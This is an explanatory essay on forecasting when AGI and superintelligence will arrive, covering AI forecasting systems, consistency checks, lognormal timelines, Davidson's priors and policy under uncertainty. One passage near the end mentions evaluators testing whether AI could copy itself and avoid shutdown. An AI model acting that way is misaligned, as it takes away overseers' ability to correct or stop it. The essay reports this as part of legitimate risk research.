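Developers can't test and correct their forecasting systems on questions about AI's progress over decades, because none have been resolved. They could use short-range questions instead, but the correction might be wrong for superintelligence. For example, if a system usually overestimates how likely events are, the correction will lower its forecasts. That would make its forecasts about AI worse, because AI forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in AI.

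A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* makes the same objection to superforecasters, who are selected for their skill at forecasting near-term politics. That skill may not carry over to the long-range future of a new technology. Developers select AI forecasters in much the same way.

Researchers can partly get around the problem by training models only on old text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He, Linying Lv and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from before a particular date, and used them to predict share price movements from financial news. The models did about as well as a much larger one that had seen later text. This shows that old text can be enough to build a useful forecaster, but the models forecast only the next day's movements.

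Language models also learn from what people have written, including thousands of opinions about when AGI will arrive. An AI that repeats the average of those opinions adds no new evidence. If it was trained before METR's November findings and can't search the web, it would also reflect timelines that many people have since revised.

Asking many AI systems helps less than it seems to. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so a bias that all the forecasts share will survive it. Averaging doesn't even remove all the noise if the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If n forecasters each have noise N, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the noise in their average is

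N × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each forecaster's noise were 0.05, averaging ten independent forecasts would reduce it to 0.005. If the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts would reduce it only to 0.032, and averaging a million would still leave 0.03.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of agreement that is hard to interpret. Its author asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three may be right, but we would also expect similar answers from forecasters who read the same sources and reason in the same way. The author was less willing to accept the systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. He decided the question was probably too unusual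 for them.

He also worries that an AI company might bias its system's forecasts, deliberately or through its choice of training text. The incentive is unusually strong for superintelligence, since an early date might attract investors and a late one might reassure regulators. Users would eventually notice a biased election forecaster because it would lose to its rivals, but they might not discover bias in superintelligence forecasts for decades.

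### Testing forecasts before the outcome

Anyone can check whether a forecast of superintelligence contradicts the forecaster's other forecasts, even though nobody can yet check its accuracy. The table shows how three rules of probability apply to timelines.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | The chance of superintelligence by 2035 and the chance of no superintelligence by 2035 must add up to 100% |
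| Consequence | If superintelligence implies AGI, it can't be likelier by 2035 than AGI is |
| Conditional | The chance of AGI by 2030, times the chance of superintelligence by 2035 given AGI by 2030, must equal the chance of both |

As a group, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 broke the consequence rule, because they expected machines to master every task 69 years before they mastered every occupation.

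Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automatic test. They measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose an AI gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader could sell the AI a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1.

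The researchers' actual measure assumes a market whose prices move as people trade. For the negation rule, if the AI gives an event probability p and gives its not happening probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing the test. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but give about 0.06, because the same gap matters more when a probability is close to zero.

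Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, some with more than one style of prompt, on questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to be more accurate. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, compared with only 0.55 for errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But contradictions were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation test more than half the time.

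Other rules were much less informative. On questions made from news articles, models that did worse on the negation rule were slightly *more* accurate. The researchers also tested few models, and better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

To test whether consistency improves forecasts, researchers built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A developer who trained an AI to pass consistency tests could therefore end up with a consistent but inaccurate forecaster, such as one that passes several of the tests by answering 50% to every question.

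The researchers have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will show whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years. Even if it does, consistency checks can't establish which timeline is right. Ann, who gives superintelligence a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, can pass every check, and so can someone who gives it a tenth of that chance and whose median arrival date is about a century away.

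### When AI expects AGI

People have already asked AI systems for dates, but most of these attempts reveal little. In *Когда искусственный интеллект станет умнее людей*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, Kot reports asking three chatbots when AI would surpass the intellectual abilities of all humanity. Claude answered 2031, Gemini 2038 and ChatGPT 2040.

These answers forecast different events. ChatGPT's 2040 was for AGI, with AI surpassing humanity's combined abilities some years later, while Claude's 2031 was for AI that could improve itself without people. Claude's answer attributed the date to "most expert estimates" and mentioned the heads of AI companies, but LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, even assuming it arrives this century.

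In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, published on an AI vendor's website, six models debated when AGI would arrive and chose from a list of dates. Five backed 2029, while GPT-5.4 argued for 2030. One of the five acknowledged survey medians of about 2040 to 2060 but preferred the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029, and it treated the other models' agreement as support. Since the models had read much the same material and then one another's arguments, their five votes are much weaker evidence than five independent forecasts.

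In an earlier experiment, language models of GPT-4o's generation estimated the probability of AGI by 2030. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. When the models graded one another's forecasts, their grades agreed closely, so they apparently applied similar standards even though their probabilities differed widely.

The blog post *2027* predicts that AI will start building smarter versions of itself in 2027. It keeps that forecast even though GPT-6 Astra's calculation for the post, which Claude checked, gave a more cautious result.

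None of these dates came from the specialised systems that have done well in tournaments. A more useful experiment would give one of those systems a precisely defined milestone, run it many times and publish every answer. It would also compare runs that could look up published timelines with runs that could not. If the system gave a very different date without that access, it had probably been copying the published timelines, much as many AI forecasters copy market prices. If the date stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the system could still have learned those timelines in training.

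## What poor forecasting implies about the date

The mixed record of experts and the amount of judgement in their timelines are reasons to spread the probability of superintelligence's arrival over more years, including the next few, rather than to expect a later date. In the same way, learning that the person who promised your parcel for Thursday is usually wrong makes both Tuesday and Saturday more likely.

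### Why wider does not mean later

A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to see this. It suits waiting times, which can't be negative and which people tend to misjudge by a factor, such as half or double. If M is the median wait, the chance of arrival within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/M) / σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and σ controls the width of the forecast. If the median is 24 years and σ is 0.5, the forecaster is about two-thirds sure that the wait will be between 15 and 40 years. If σ is 1.5, the range for the same level of confidence is 5 to 108 years.

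| Median wait | σ | Arrival within 4 years | Wait of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.5 | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 24 years | 1.5 | 12% | 31% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | over 99% | about 0% |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 82% | 0.5% |

Widening the curve moves every probability towards 50%, so it raises the chance of arrival by any date before the median and lowers it for any date after. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, if it comes this century. The rest of that forecast fits a σ of about 0.8, which gives roughly a 1% chance of arrival within four years. A sceptic who thinks such experts are overconfident should raise that 1%. Lifland and colleagues, who think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, are closer to the bottom half of the table. The sceptic should lower the probabilities there, but 82% would still be alarming.

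Some of the confusion comes from summarising a lopsided curve with one number. If the median stays at 24 years while σ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the mean wait grows from 27 years to 74, but the most likely time moves from 19 years away to two and a half. Someone could truthfully report that the forecast had moved later, earlier or not at all, depending on whether they used the mean, the most likely time or the median.

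To justify a later date, a sceptic needs evidence that forecasters err in one direction. Such evidence exists, but people dispute whether it supports later or earlier dates. Naam argues that real work at OpenAI and Google is running well behind the forecasts, while Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because METR found faster progress than they had expected. Both argue from data about AI, and neither conclusion follows from experts' generally poor record at forecasting.

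Distrust of forecasters can also change a listener's estimate of the date if she has a view of her own. Suppose that before hearing any forecast she would give superintelligence a 5% chance within four years, and that she weighs a forecaster's view and her own equally. A forecast of 99% would raise her estimate to 52%, and a forecast of almost zero would lower it to about 2.5%. The less she trusts forecasters, the closer she stays to her own 5%, so the source of that number matters a great deal.

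### Ignoring the experts altogether

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out what such a starting point might look like. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since heard only how much labour and computing power the field uses and that nobody has built AGI. He sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Superintelligence could arrive at the same time as AGI in this sense, but not before it.

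The method extends a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster pretends to have seen one success and b failures, so she gives the first year a chance of 1/(b + 1). After m years without success, the chance she gives the next year has fallen to 1/(b + m + 1).

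To get the chance of success within n years, she multiplies the chances of failing in each of them:

(b + m)/(b + m + 1) × (b + m + 1)/(b + m + 2) × … × (b + m + n − 1)/(b + m + n)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (b + m)/(b + m + n) as the chance of no success at all. The chance of success is therefore

P = n / (b + m + n)

By the end of 2026, researchers will have been trying to build AGI for 70 years, so m is 70. Laplace's rule sets b at 1, which gives AGI a 12% chance in the next ten years. But it also implies that scientists in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson thinks this is absurd, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. He prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which sets b at 299 and lowers the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 from 12% to 2.6%.

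He chose that value by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. The last column of the table applies the formula to the next ten years.

| Comparison | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2 | 12% |
| Technologies that a scientific field set out to build, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 8% |
| The same, conservative reading | 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
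| The same, lowest defensible value | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 5% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 4% |

Davidson considers all these comparisons weak. The best data are for mathematical conjectures, which he thinks resemble AGI least. The most relevant comparison uses eleven scientific and technological efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years, but all eleven succeeded. He says people could reasonably arrive at numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

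So ignoring the experts doesn't remove the need for judgement, because somebody still has to choose b, and the reasonable-looking choices in the table change the answer almost 40-fold. Setting b at 1 expresses a strong opinion about how easy AGI seemed in 1956, even though it looks neutral. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the first ten years also rises from 91% to 99% if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. Davidson avoids this by first deciding how likely success is over a period such as twenty years and then working back to b.

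The formula is more useful for checking the common argument that seventy years of failure show AGI must be far away. If b is 299, those years reduce the chance for the coming year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance is therefore relying mostly on a prior belief that it would take centuries, and should defend that belief directly. The same failures lower an optimist's estimate much more, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72 if b is 1.

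Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system. His central estimates for AGI by 2036, made in 2021, were 4% with calendar years, 8% with research and 15% with computing power. After combining them and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, puts the same combined forecast at about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

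These figures don't account for what AI can do. The person in isolation would give the same answer whether the best system of 2026 could write software for a week or could barely write a sentence. Davidson admits this, and says he excluded such evidence so that readers could add it afterwards. In 2021, today's systems would have been evidence for an earlier date, but the lack of AGI in the years since is evidence for a later one. He calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

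Readers can add the missing evidence with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose today's AI would be ten times as likely to exist if AGI were less than ten years away as it would be if AGI were further off. Then 2.6% becomes 21%, and 12% becomes 58%. The factor of ten is another judgement, but someone who trusts no forecaster can still consider how surprising today's AI would be if AGI were fifty years away.

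### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these probabilities partly because of legitimacy. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, especially when the restriction hurts some people much more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who lose from such a ban are entitled to a better justification than a forecaster's feeling that the risk is about 10%.

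They also worry about officials multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% chance seems to justify almost anything, so a small error in the estimate can decide whether a government stops AI development. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the high end of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk was at least a hundred times the low end of the superforecasters'.

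Narayanan and Kapoor are less critical of forecasts of AI milestones. These events are not unique, forecasters can build up a record on them, and governments can use the forecasts for lower-stakes decisions, such as preparing for job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor do object to how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, a forecast the two agree with. But the question only requires AI to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is too weak a test to matter for policy.

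Instead of forecasts, they want policies that suit many possible levels of risk and help even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is too strict. Fire insurance would fail it, because it loses money for anyone whose house can't burn down. A policy should also work tolerably if the risk is high, a case their essay discusses much less. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger is itself a forecast, and it needs the same kind of defence as the forecasts they reject.

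Governments can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number, since doing nothing is sensible only if the chance is low enough. If preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth paying for when

p > C / L

Spending $2 billion to prevent $100 billion of damage makes sense if the probability of that damage is above 2%, so a government doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is strongest against expensive restrictions, which make sense only if the probability is high, and much weaker against cheap preparation.

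### Planning across broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the same uncertainty, and thinks people should plan for a broad range of dates rather than choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, so anyone with a narrow forecast must believe their judgment is better than that of nearly all of them. Earlier in 2026, Ord's median forecast for AI that could transform civilisation was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away.

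Forecasters known for early dates often have broad timelines too. Before his recent revision, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but he gave it only a 27% chance of doing so by then and a 10% chance of taking until after 2050. Ord divided that forecast into American presidential terms and got 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore about two-thirds of the probability.

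Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date they like best, and against waiting for experts to agree, which may not happen until it is too late. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk are neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, and writing it may still be the best thing its author could do.

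That calculation depends on the distribution's median as well as its width. If a forecaster's median is one year, the book has only a 14% chance of being in time, even with σ at 1.5. Several forecasters have moved much closer to a one-year median since Ord wrote. "Be broad" is good advice for someone who has no idea whom to believe, but she can't use it to decide whether to write the book.

Respecting all experts equally is also hard to justify if only some have looked at the latest evidence. And people with a broad forecast don't have to divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities. If superintelligence arrived early, there would be less time and fewer people would be prepared, so an extra year of work might achieve more in that case even if it is less likely. Ord accepts that early work has this advantage, but thinks the larger benefits of some slow projects can outweigh it.

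### Ranges and robust plans

A forecaster who finds any single probability too precise can give a range instead, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. In the insurance example, preparation is worthwhile above 2%, so a range of 2.6% to 12%, though wide, is enough to justify it. Allowing for Davidson's most pessimistic value extends the range to 0.3% to 12%, which includes values on both sides of the threshold and so shows that the evidence can't settle whether to prepare.

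Someone still has to choose the ends of the range, and a cautious enough person will end up with 0% to 100%. Ranges can also lead to bad choices. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if superintelligence arrives by 2036, another pays $100 if it doesn't, and each costs $40. Buying both guarantees a $20 profit. But a person whose range for arrival is 30% to 70%, and who buys only what looks profitable across the whole range, will turn down both tickets if they are offered separately. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a problem of this kind in 2010. Defenders of imprecise probabilities have proposed better decision rules, but they don't agree on which one to use.

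A related proposal is to show how a probability varies with the assumptions behind it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but would rather tell readers that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. This shows more of the uncertainty, but it can reassure people too much. If nine out of ten equally plausible models give a risk of 1% and the tenth gives 50%, the risk is "probably 1%", but anyone buying insurance should use the average, which is 5.9%.

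Robust decision-making starts from plans instead of probabilities. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that never does terribly. They often measure this by regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. This example uses invented costs, in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival in 4 to 20 years | Later arrival | Largest regret |
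|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare in stages | 40 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Start an emergency programme | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Preparing in stages has the smallest worst-case regret, and the analyst can reach this result without saying when superintelligence will arrive. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's request for policies that work across a range of estimates. But the result is sensitive to the assumed costs. If the emergency programme cost 15 instead of 25 in the last future, it would have the smallest worst-case regret.

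Probabilities also still affect which policy costs less. With a median of 24 years and σ at 1.5, preparing in stages costs about $12 billion on average and the emergency programme $24 billion. With a median of one year and the same σ, staged preparation costs $35 billion and the emergency programme $21 billion. A government that ignored the forecasts altogether would lose the chance to distinguish these situations.

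### Early checks on distant forecasts

Forecasters can make a distant date more useful by saying in advance which nearer events would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions about checkable events. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

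A good question needs an uncertain answer. People learn little on average from asking about an event that would transform their forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or about one that everybody expects. In an example from a companion study, a worried participant starts with a 25% risk and gives some event a 20% chance. She would learn something either way, because her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

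On average, the new questions due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of those popular questions was about human-machine intelligence parity, the same subject as the question Narayanan and Kapoor found too weak. Its answer would give superforecasters about 0.14% of the information they would get from knowing whether extinction will happen. The answer to a new question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would give about 1.7%, and the best new question only about 6%. McCaslin and colleagues relied on eight people's quick guesses about tiny probabilities, and nobody yet knows whether those people will revise their estimates as they said they would.

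The companion study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, suggests that early checks may settle less than people hope. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The best shared test the two groups found was whether evaluators such as METR would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

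The worried group and the sceptics both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Test scores can't do much to close this 405-year gap, because the two groups already agree that AI will become very capable.

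Early checks should work better for forecasts of superintelligence's date than for forecasts of extinction, because milestones such as automated research come before superintelligence. METR's November findings served as an unplanned check. The AI Futures Project changed its dates in response within days, but critics who had not said beforehand what they expected METR to find could leave their views unchanged.

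Naam and the AI Futures Project could do this deliberately with the measure they disagree about, the length of real research tasks that AI can manage at OpenAI. Each side could publish three probabilities that TED-AI will arrive by 2030: its current one, the one it would hold if that length doubled at least three times during 2027, and the one it would hold if the length doubled less than once that year. A forecaster who gives the same probability in all three cases doesn't think the measure helps predict the date, and should say which measure does.
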